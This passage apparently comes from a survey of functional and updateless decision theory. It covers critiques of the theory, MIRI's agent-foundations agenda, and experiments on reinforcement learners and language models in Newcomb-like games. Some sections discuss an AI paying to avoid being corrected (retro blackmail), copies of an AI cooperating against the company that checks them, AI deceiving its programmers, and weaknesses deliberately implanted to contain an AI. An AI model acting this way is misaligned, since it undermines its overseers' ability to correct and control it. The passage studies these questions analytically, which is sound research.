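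Demski gave the strongest reply in the comments. MacAskill's description gives probabilities for how the game could have gone, and under them an agent that takes Left almost always leaves unharmed and $100 richer than one that takes Right. Demski compares the player who sees the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds and complains that the bet was irrational. He adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to face it, and should judge a policy by how it does across that whole process.

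MacAskill had objected in advance that judging choices by prior probabilities makes people ignore what they learn. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, would have to order avocado. Demski replies that the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" scores best by the prior. This answers the sandwich case but not the bomb case, where the best policy by the prior does require ignoring what the player sees. The gambler also differs from the player in that he has already lost his money, while she can still save her life for $100.

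Demski also argues that CDT and EDT agents would often choose FDT for their future decisions if they could, and that FDT agents would keep it. This argument does not extend to Bomb for CDT agents. The predictor in Bomb is long dead, so a CDT agent that rewrote itself today would make an exception for her, as the agent at 7:00 did for its early predictor.

Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulated player saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, its answer has no bearing on what to do about a visible bomb, and UDT also recommends Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the player does on seeing a bomb. The player may then be the simulation. The commenter pointed out that a purely selfish player should still take Right, because a simulation has nothing to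 lose and a real person would burn. UDT doesn't allow for values that refer to oneself, so it gives weight to what happens to the player's copies. The commenter thought this was a problem for people but not for an AI, because nobody needs to make an AI selfish.

The dispute has changed little since. In August 2025, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defended FDT against Bomb by appealing again to subjunctive dependence between player and predictor. A June 2026 blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, sides with the philosophers. Anyone who would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging has the same reason to take Right in Bomb, while those who would pay have already rejected Guaranteed Payoffs.

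### When do two processes run the same function?

MacAskill's other main complaint is that FDT's advice is often indeterminate. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign only where the ordinary one doesn't. The two machines compute different functions if the foreign sign means what ours does, but the same function in different notations if it means the opposite. MacAskill thinks that which description is correct depends only on how we interpret the symbols. Whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm, and therefore how many boxes the agent should take, would then also be a matter of interpretation.

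The calculator example is weaker than it seems. A simulation that prints "two" whenever the agent would take one box is as useful to a predictor as any other, provided that she knows the code. To apply FDT, the agent needs to know how her prediction would vary with its output, and a consistent change of labels doesn't affect that. Dai's original algorithm already allowed for programs whose output was related but not equal to the agent's.

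Another of MacAskill's examples is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, a process computes a function if some mapping links its states to the steps of the calculation, and a large enough process may fit many such mappings. MacAskill supposes that part of the American economy happens to match the FDT algorithm in this way. To imagine a different output, the agent would then have to imagine a different economy as well, though the economy is plainly irrelevant to the choice of boxes. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must rule out such matches, and that nobody had such an account.

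He gave several reasons not to abandon the theory. Bayesians already accept that two reasonable people may start from different probabilities, so they might also accept that a graph of logical dependence is part of an agent's beliefs and not part of the world. Anyone who thinks that consciousness or suffering depends on what a brain computes also needs there to be some fact about which computations are running. Finally, modal UDT shows that the idea can be made exact in a simplified setting. The first reply has a drawback, because if the graph is only a matter of belief, an agent with a different graph can take both boxes without making any mistake that FDT identifies.

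Schwarz doubts that the required suppositions make sense even when everyone agrees on which function is running. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if FDT recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two would imply that box B is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. He also asks what else should change with the supposed output, such as whether FDT's answers to other problems stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be contradictory, and that people often manage to think about how others predict them. Their reply makes it plausible that a method for handling such suppositions exists, but does not supply one.

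The missing method matters when the predictor is crude. Suppose Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and a predictor looks only at nationality. The predictor runs nothing like the player's algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill objected that most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem are like this, and that the argument for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Demski was not sure that anyone should take one box against such a predictor, but he added that there might still be a weak dependence, for example if a tenth of Scots had heard a fairy tale that influenced how they reason about the problem.

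MacAskill also imagines gradually changing a lesion into a predictor. At some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from taking both boxes to taking one, which he finds implausible. Demski answered that every theory of expected utility has such thresholds, since a slight change in value can change which option is best. The reply works if dependence comes in degrees, or if the agent is unsure whether the dependence exists and assigns it a probability. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula uses probabilities to account for a predictor's errors, but it does not specify how far something between a lesion and a predictor depends on the agent's function.

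## How the work became part of AI safety research

Philosophers judged these theories by the choices they recommended in particular cases, but MIRI paid people to develop them because its researchers expected someone to build machines more intelligent than humans and believed nobody could yet say exactly what it would mean for such a machine to choose well. Their arguments for the work changed as it moved from forum posts to workshops and then to a written research agenda.

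### Reading lists and early plans

In 2010, Nesov posted *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*. He suggested Drescher's book, a draft of Yudkowsky's paper and 13 forum posts, mostly on decision theory, followed by textbooks on logic, set theory, topology and algebra. One reader noticed that the list contained no existing AI research and asked whether this mathematics had ever helped with a practical problem such as vision or language processing. The reader worried that the forum might be "merely a mathematical social club".

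Nesov replied that the main mystery was how to define a safe AI's goal, and that nobody needed to know how to pursue a goal efficiently until they knew which goal they wanted. He hoped decision theory would show how to find the preferences in any agent's program, including those of humans. The reader proposed building something more like "an advanced altruistic human", which could improve its own reasoning and then help with the remaining problems. Nesov pointed out that a safe AI would have to keep its original goal through a vast number of changes it only partly understood, and he doubted that even humanity could do this.

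The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) listed Yudkowsky's paper on TDT among the organization's key achievements and presented the forum's progress on decision theory as a model for solving other problems. If donations held steady, the Institute planned to invite four to eight more associates to work on AI, decision theory and related fields. With another $500,000, it would also run a two-week summer program to introduce talented mathematics students to the subject. Notes on a conversation with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) show that the Institute's visiting fellows had already been working to formalize UDT.

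The work impressed few outsiders. In the 2011 forum thread *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, a member claimed that essentially no academics thought the Institute was doing high-quality research. Someone replied that the philosopher David Chalmers had praised the decision theory work.

Part of the difficulty was that the Institute had not clearly stated what it was trying to solve. Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, first tried to do so in *So You Want to Save the World* (2011). His long list of open problems included developing a "reflective" decision theory, for an agent considering changes to its own decision rule, and a version of TDT without its known bugs. He gave the five-and-ten problem as an example of a bug, but a commenter told him he had described a different problem. In 2012, *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* estimated that a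 proper account would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of Muehlhauser's and $40,000 for other contributors.

### The workshops

In November 2012, Yudkowsky spent a week working on logic and probability with Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI (2013) counted this as its first research workshop. The week produced their result on probabilities that describe themselves, which encouraged the organization to hold more workshops.

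In April 2013, MIRI announced a new strategy of doing less public outreach and making mathematics its main research priority (MIRI 2013). It hoped to turn "philosophy problems", which nobody could yet state clearly, into "math problems" such as the Löbian obstacle. One precedent it cited was Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, which it described as a development of Hofstadter's superrationality.

MIRI's reasons for this choice were mostly practical. A mathematician can become interested in a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's beliefs about AI, and Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours of it appearing online. Research on strategy required agreement on many more assumptions, and few people could do it well. A small workshop cost about $5,000. These are good reasons for a small charity to prefer mathematics, but they do not show that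 the problems it could state precisely mattered most for safety.

MIRI gave a further reason in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). One participant argued that technical problems attracted more capable people, who might then think about strategy as well, and that some strategic insights would come only from trying to build the systems. When someone asked what the workshops had taught MIRI about strategy, the answer was very little so far.

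The workshops brought in new people. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 227 people made serious applications in the second half of that year. MIRI considered 60 of them promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop in 2013. One attendee, Nate Soares, had prepared by working through textbooks on MIRI's list of recommended courses. He replaced Muehlhauser as director in 2015.

MIRI's *Research Workshops* records that Dai, Drescher and Slepnev joined Yudkowsky in Berkeley in September 2013 for a week on decision theory. Kenny Easwaran, whose 2007 blog post had described Von Korff's ideas, was there too. The group extended the work on Löbian cooperation and made some progress on formalizing UDT. In 2015, MIRI held three introductory workshops on logical decision theory. Ben Levinstein attended the last of them and later wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Soares.

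Discussion also moved to new websites. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to November 2014 and the Alignment Forum, which covers AI safety research more broadly, to July 2018.

### Two research agendas

MIRI set out its program in full in a technical report by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They looked for problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would help with safe AI in particular rather than powerful AI in general. They also wanted problems that nobody could safely leave to an AI. For example, an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers could not be trusted to research how to prevent deception, whereas an AI with poor vision could still do useful research on computer vision.

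They chose six topics. Four concerned how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has:

- how an agent should model a world that contains it
- decision theory
- reasoning under logical uncertainty
- trusting agents more intelligent than oneself

The other two were tolerance of programmers' mistakes and specifying good goals. Nesov had hoped in 2010 that decision theory would explain what human preferences are, but this agenda treats specifying goals as a separate problem.

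*Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant first published as an illustrated series in 2018, explains why these topics belong together. It compares Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, a robot acting in the real world. The standard mathematical models of rational agents describe agents like Alexei, who affects the game only through a controller, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy's choice is part of the world she acts in, her mind is too small to hold an accurate model of that world, and she is made of parts that she or others can alter.

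Emmy's situation raises four kinds of problem:

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Decision theory | How can an agent compare actions when its own choice is part of the world? |
| Embedded world-models | How can it reason about a world larger than its mind? |
| Robust delegation | How can it build a more intelligent successor that keeps its goals? |
| Subsystem alignment | How can it prevent its own parts from pursuing other goals? |

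Demski and Garrabrant list logical counterfactuals, worlds that contain copies or predictors of the agent, and updatelessness about logic under the heading of decision theory. All three topics came from the work of 2009 to 2012. They are now part of a wider question about agents like Emmy, who are part of the world they reason about, so someone can take them seriously without having a view on Newcomb's problem.

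A reader of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), the forum version of this part, asked what was so hard to formalize about the reasoning people use when they easily choose $10 over $5. Demski answered that people also make absurd predictions about actions they would never take. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may imagine that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This is harmless because she takes the $10 anyway. In the five-and-ten problem, a formal reasoner has the same kind of belief about taking the $10, so it takes the $5.

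Another reader proposed giving every action an infinitesimal chance of happening, so that the agent could always calculate what would follow from it. Garrabrant replied that this works if nothing else in the world depends on the agent's private randomness, but that the designer would then have separated the agent from its environment by hand. He imagined twins who each face the five-and-ten problem and get nothing if they choose differently. If each twin's program ignores proofs about its own choice but accepts a proof that the other takes $5, then by Löb's theorem both can end up taking $5. The reader answered that the twins' randomness would prevent such a proof. They did not settle how an agent could find the boundary between itself and its environment on its own.

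### Would the machine correct its own mistakes?

The oldest argument for the research was that a self-improving AI must keep its goals as it changes. An obvious objection is that an intelligent machine would notice a bad decision rule and replace it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein answer that the machine would judge each replacement by its present rule. They illustrate this with a problem called retro blackmail:

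1. A researcher obtains an AI's original source code. She has a virus that will cost her and the AI $150 million each, unless the AI pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the AI will pay.
2. Before she decides, the AI has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will always refuse.
3. If the original code shows that the AI would use this chance, she never releases the virus.
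4. A CDT agent does not use it because, like the agent that rewrote itself at 7:00, it treats predictions from its old code as fixed.

For the same reason, the agent would have declined to rewrite itself even before she got the code. It also thinks the correction could cost it money, because if the virus comes anyway, it loses $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might pay $49 million to avoid being corrected, depending on how one models the case.

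This counters the claim that any intelligent agent would arrive at a good decision theory by itself. It gives less support to the argument about goals, because the CDT agent wants the same things before and after it rewrites itself, and only gets less of them when someone has read its old code. Soares and Fallenstein therefore describe what drifts as an "optimization target", which combines the agent's preferences with its way of imagining alternatives. A designer mainly worried that an AI will stop valuing what people value has more reason to study the Löbian obstacle, which concerns whether an agent can trust its successors at all.

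Soares and Fallenstein also consider what to do if nobody completes the theory in time. Programmers might have the AI work out which decision theory people would have chosen after thinking for longer. They would then have to trust the AI to make that choice well using its first decision theory. Programmers who settled for CDT would still need the research, because CDT requires a graph with a node for the agent's action, and in a real machine many transistors produce that action and may overheat or break.

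### Copies and programmers

The most direct reason to expect AI systems to face Newcomblike problems is that people can copy and inspect software, whereas a human being rarely meets an exact copy of themselves or anyone who has read their mind. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict its move with 90% accuracy.

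Suppose the programmers make the move they expect from the AI. With payoffs of 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects, the AI expects:

- from cooperating: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- from defecting: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

A CDT agent still defects. With these payoffs, however, cooperating is better only if the programmers predict the AI's choice correctly more than 75% of the time, and reading some of its code may not make them that accurate. They must also act on their prediction, because if they would cooperate regardless of what they expected, the AI would do better by defecting.

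The argument is stronger for copies, since two runs of the same program on the same input give the same output unless randomness is involved. But it shows only that the situations will arise, and people may not want an AI to handle them as FDT recommends. A company that uses one copy of a system to check another's work would not want the two to cooperate against the company. Decision theory still matters in that case, but as a way to predict what the copies might do.

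### Understanding before building

The 2014 agenda's main argument is that engineers should know what problem a system is meant to solve before they trust it to solve it. It cites an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, given the task of designing an oscillator, turned the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Tests can miss such solutions, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted an explanation of why a system should also behave well outside its tests.

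Soares and Fallenstein wanted an account of good decisions similar to Claude Shannon's account of ideal chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere machine could play chess, because neither player's next move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950, Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea explains what a practical program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that people have often built things before understanding them, but argued that doing so is too dangerous when a mistake could kill people.

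One weakness of the comparison is that Shannon knew the rules of chess and what counted as winning, while two-boxers and one-boxers still disagree about what counts as choosing well. A forum critic complained more broadly that research in decision theory might lead to safe AI, but so might basic research in almost any field. In the critic's example, solid-state physics could produce technologies that make people richer and politics more stable. To answer this, MIRI had to describe the steps between the theory and a safe machine. The agenda describes the early steps but says that much of the later work must wait until people have designs for such machines.

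This argument also explains why MIRI's researchers denied that they planned to program an AI with FDT. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that their goal was to understand decision-making, and that they were not directly looking for practical algorithms. In 2018, MIRI's Rob Bensinger called it a misunderstanding to think that MIRI planned to build FDT into an AI. He said the staff studied decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination revealed gaps in their understanding of good reasoning. An objection to FDT's advice in a problem such as Bomb therefore does not refute the argument for the research. But without a plan to use FDT in an AI, the research is also harder to evaluate, since no one can test whether FDT makes an AI safer.

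### Flaws that others could exploit

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, suggests that even a superintelligent system might make obviously bad decisions in rare situations. In one of his examples, a game with two boxes, a predictor puts a debt of $1 in the box she expects the player to choose and a prize of $3 in the other.

A CDT agent treats the contents as fixed. If it gives box A a probability p of holding the prize, the expected value of choosing A is 4p − 1 dollars and that of choosing B is 3 − 4p. Whatever p is, at least one is $1 or more, so the agent plays. If the predictor is always right, the agent loses $1 every round.

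Such a flaw matters only if it survives training and further learning, but a system that learned from its losses might stop playing. Casper's definition includes this stability. A flaw may last because it almost never causes trouble in ordinary use, so nothing prompts the system or its designers to correct it. A flawed rule could also become permanent if an AI that followed it designed its own successors.

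Casper adds that some weaknesses might be useful, because designers could deliberately implant them to help contain a system they did not trust. Making an AI impossible to exploit is therefore an advantage only if its goals are acceptable, since an AI that no one can blackmail may also be impossible to pressure into shutting down.

### Outside reviews and neural networks

The best-known early criticism came from Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He thought it would be extremely dangerous to let a powerful AI act on a mathematical theory of good goals, because the theory might contain a mistake. He preferred a "tool" that calculates the results of possible actions and shows them to people, as a map program suggests routes. The Institute's defenders replied that such a tool would still have to predict what would happen under each plan,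 including how people would react to its advice. Karnofsky's proposal avoids giving the machine control, but the tool would need sound counterfactuals, so Nesov's earlier warning about spurious proofs applies to it as well.

MIRI remained small, with an annual budget of about $1 million according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell, asked its technical advisers and outside academics to review MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could fund, but it still gave MIRI $500,000. Others were more favorable, and *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, a post from late 2016, referred donors to endorsements by Daniel Dewey, Nick Beckstead, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ben Hoskin. Open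 Philanthropy made a larger grant in 2017, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had strongly praised *Logical Induction*.

By then, the most capable AI systems were neural networks, and their programmers did not write a decision theory into them. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs score well, and the trained network may act like a CDT agent in one situation and an EDT agent in another. Casper sees no inherent reason to expect an advanced AI to follow a single coherent decision theory. MIRI began holding workshops on machine learning in August 2016, alongside its older program.

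Defenders of the research can reply that a theory may describe a system even if nobody designed the system to follow it. Casper considers decision theory relevant to the extent that its principles predict what an agent will do in a particular class of situations. This claim is more modest than the 2014 agenda's, and experiments can test it. It gives less support to work on proof search and halting oracles, because a network can predict a copy of itself without proving anything about it.

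### After MIRI

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders no longer expected researchers to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe before someone built it, and they wanted governments to halt its development. The agent-foundations team left the organization that year. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's judgment that time was too short doesn't settle whether the theoretical problems were the right ones to study.

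The work has continued beyond the tiling research of Demski and colleagues. Kosoy has kept developing infra-Bayesianism, and Oesterheld has studied program equilibrium and related questions at Carnegie Mellon University, where Vincent Conitzer leads a laboratory on cooperation between AI systems. The academic work has mostly concerned games between programs, where researchers can state theorems without first agreeing on what a rational agent should do.

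Dai still considers the subject important, and in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (November 2025) he listed decision theory among the AI safety problems he had tried to make clearer to others. He had argued in another post that month that companies and governments are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see a serious unsolved problem, but may go ahead if they do not understand the problem. On this view, explaining an obscure problem can be worth more than making progress on a familiar one. For decision theory, this means showing the people who deploy AI what could go wrong if its decision theory is bad, which does not require finishing UDT. The blackmail and Prisoner's Dilemma cases have so far made this clear mainly to readers who already accept the assumptions behind them.

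## Tests with learning systems and language models

A system trained by reward can learn to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem even when always taking one would earn it twice as much. Whether it does depends on what the predictor foresees and how the trainer calculates the reward. Theorists first studied this with simple learning programs. More recent tests use language models, whose training text contains much of the debate.

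### Learners whose policy a predictor can read

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually favors the actions that have brought the highest rewards. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran ordinary algorithms of this kind on Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They reported that the algorithms reached "the well known maximum expected utility solution". That description does not settle the old dispute between CDT and EDT, since proponents of each say their theory maximizes expected utility.

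*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies programs that estimate the reward for each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. The environment can respond both to the action a program takes and to its policy, including the probability of each action.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the program takes one box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. She puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p, and the other box always holds 5. Taking one box therefore earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5. The program's average across both choices is 5 + 5p.

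| Probability of taking one box | Reward for one box | Reward for both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, taking both boxes gives 5 more reward than taking one. A program that keeps trying both actions learns this and takes both boxes more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the program's average reward falls towards 5.

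Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner explores enough and settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the learner is following that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. Yudkowsky had hoped to adapt a related idea of Jeffrey's for TDT, but for these learners ratifiability rules out the policy that earns the most.

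The result changes if the predictor forecasts each action with a fixed accuracy. The program then usually finds the box full when it tries taking one box and empty when it tries taking both, so it can learn to take one. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while someone who knows its source code predicts only the probabilities.

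A learner that stops exploring may keep taking one box because it never finds out that taking both pays more. But this is luck, since the learner could equally get stuck on a bad policy.

Copies of a learner have a similar problem. If a program plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing policy alone. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Two copies that learn from the rewards of individual actions can therefore settle on defecting, even though both would do better by cooperating.

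Some learners never settle on a policy. In a version of Death in Damascus in which Death knows only the probability that the traveler will choose each city, the best policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that nearly always takes the action with the highest current estimated value cannot settle on that policy. Bell and colleagues also tested rock-paper-scissors with a reward of 1 for winning and a penalty of 10 for losing, against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities. The learners swung between moves in longer and longer cycles, though the researchers could not prove that this must happen.

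Bell and colleagues use a self-driving car as their practical example. Suppose the car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. The results may favor careful driving. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they never take risks, drivers may cut them off more often. The paper cites reports of people bullying cautious autonomous vehicles, which is evidence that AI systems can face problems in which people respond to their policy, even if nobody reads their code. However, Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike, because much of a car's environment responds only to what the car does.

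### Learners that compare whole policies

A learner could avoid the trap by estimating each policy's average reward, as in the last column of the table. It would then find that always taking one box earns the most. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work in which learners of this kind reach the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that compares policies using Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their Newcomb test, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box may hold $10, so taking only the opaque box is better when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent's choice switched at that accuracy.

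The programmers had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The test shows that the program calculates correctly when someone has specified how the prediction depends on its policy, but not that an agent could discover this dependence, a problem FDT also leaves open. Aryal and colleagues claim that their agent, unlike an EDT agent, takes one box for the right reason, but both agents make the same choice in this test.

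Another of their experiments did involve learning, though not a predictor. The agent chose repeatedly between two gambles. In risky worlds, the gamble that paid out more often also carried a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent prepared for the worst case, while an ordinary Bayesian agent started with a probability that the world was risky. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian agent's starting probability was 1%, it typically scored about 610 below the best policy, while the infra-Bayesian agent scored about 10 below it. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew this, it scored only 0.4 below the best policy, while the infra-Bayesian agent scored about 40 below it.

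Agents that learn about each other must each model something as complicated as themselves. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes a class of policies large enough to include the agents that reason about that class. It relies on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. If every agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts on it, the agents approach a Nash equilibrium. The theory therefore explains how agents could consistently predict one another, but in a single Prisoner's Dilemma that equilibrium is still mutual defection.

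In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues proposed testing an agent in many environments that simulate it and respond to what it would do. They argued that an agent needs to reflect on its own behavior to do well across these environments. This would be a broader test than Newcomb's problem, since an agent could not pass by learning one answer.

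### What language models know and what they prefer

Language models can answer questions about decision theory directly, but their answers mix understanding with opinion. In 2024, Oesterheld and several colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* to measure the two separately. The current version, called DTBench, has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, as Epoch AI explains:

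- 407 questions test skill and have objectively correct answers. A second expert checked each answer, and random guessing scores 40%.
- 130 questions test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box. These have no agreed answers.

The separation matters because a committed two-boxer can know exactly what EDT recommends. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a 2026 forum post, the 2024 paper found that models with more skill in decision theory and models with higher scores on general tests were both more likely to take one box. Understanding these problems may make one-boxing more attractive, but the correlation does not establish this, because more capable models also differ in their training text and in how companies train them to answer.

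The skill questions have since become too easy to distinguish the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. The same project compares models' ratings of 1,461 arguments, on subjects including decision theory, philosophy and AI risk, with those of human experts. Even the best model remains well below the estimated ceiling on that test. Models can therefore solve almost all the prepared problems but are less reliable at judging arguments, which researchers would need them to do on open questions.

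Informal tests of language models' preferences have given nearly uniform results. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every model tested took one box, though none cited FDT or UDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the test with models from early 2026 and added other puzzles. The models took one box, smoked in the smoking lesion problem and gave the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty. Later in 2026, researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct decision theory 100 times each, and both named FDT every time.

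### Why a stated preference is weak evidence

These answers do not show how the models would choose in practice. In the classification by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent following any of five of the six theories takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so that answer rules out only ordinary CDT. Taking one box and smoking is a more distinctive combination, and the one Yudkowsky wanted. But he and others have been explaining it online since 2009, so a model can give both answers by repeating what they wrote.

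The wording of some answers suggests that models learned them from forum discussions. A commenter on *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* noticed that models called the predictor "Omega", as forum members do and most philosophers don't. The post's author also found, in preliminary results, that models cooperated with a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma less often than they took one box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have the same structure. Updateless CDT would take one box and defect against the twin, but so would a model that had learned the popular answer to Newcomb's problem and did not recognise the resemblance.

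*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a study of ways to influence models by altering their internal activity, includes a set of Newcomb questions with two opposite instructions. One tells the model to answer as someone who trusts predictors and takes one box, and the other as someone who prefers guaranteed rewards and takes both. If a model can follow either instruction, its choice of one box or two is little evidence of its own decision procedure.

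Varying the details of Newcomb's problem would be more informative. An agent that calculates as EDT or FDT does should switch to taking both boxes once the predictor's accuracy is close enough to chance, while a model that has only memorized "take one box" would not. Even a model that switched might have learned the calculation only as an exercise, and might decide differently when it had a task to finish.

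### Training a model against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports a 2026 experiment in which researchers changed how a language model chose and then checked whether its stated views changed too. They trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of itself. In one version, two stallholders at a fair must each hold their prices or slash them. If both players cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

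Copies of a language model do not always act alike, because the model chooses its words partly at random. They share only a probability of cooperating, as in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. If that probability is p, each copy earns p on average, so the best shared policy is to always cooperate. But a copy would earn 1 more by defecting in any single response.

At each training step, the researchers collected 16 responses to each version of the game and graded each response by its average payoff against the other 15. They then made responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The grades depend on how many of the 16 cooperate:

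| Responses that cooperate | Grade for cooperating | Grade for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Defecting always earns a higher grade than cooperating, so training makes it more common even as the group's average grade falls. Bell and colleagues proved their theorem only for learners that estimate the value of each action. This method adjusts the model's behavior directly, but it also reinforces whichever action earns the higher grade.

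After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory when researchers asked it directly. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Training it to defect had therefore affected its answers to abstract questions that were not in the training.

The new opinion depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether it was irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same problem, it answered no all 20 times both before and after training, and its reasoning tended to end in agreement with the forum that cooperation is rational. Mentioning who holds the view was enough to reverse most of the effect, so a questionnaire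 with only one of these questions would have been misleading.

The model also recognized the stallholders' problem as a familiar kind of puzzle. Its first response mentioned Newcomb's problem and Hofstadter's superrationality, and added that many such puzzles are "designed to elicit this cooperation when the opponent is a copy". The model then cooperated, but this is weak evidence of what it would do in ordinary work that doesn't resemble a textbook dilemma.

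One commenter on the post, who generally prefers FDT, thought that FDT should probably recommend defecting here too. A possible reason is that the training rewards a response only for beating the group's average. Nobody beats the average if everyone cooperates or if everyone defects, so the training reinforces mutual cooperation no more than mutual defection. The experiment still shows how training can change a model's views, but it is less clear that the training taught the model to make a mistake.

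Grading would have the opposite effect if the trainer gave each response the payoff it would earn against an identical response, because cooperating would then score 1 and defecting 0. Oesterheld (2019) had made a related point about agents that try to maximize a score from an overseer. The agent has a decision theory, the overseer uses one to calculate the score, and which of the two describes the agent's behavior depends on the situation. Developers may therefore influence a model's decision theory through the way they score its actions, even if they never mention decision theory.

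The researchers chose their design to produce the effect with few resources, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models on exact copies of this game. They expect the pressure to be weaker and less consistent in more varied training with many agents, though companies may do far more of that training. They also think later training might easily reverse the change. Nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in a commercial model.

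### Copies, strangers and supervisors

A model can also write a program to play for it, as in the games that *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* studies. Observers can read the program and see exactly what rule it follows, which a questionnaire doesn't allow. But the model may choose differently when it acts directly.

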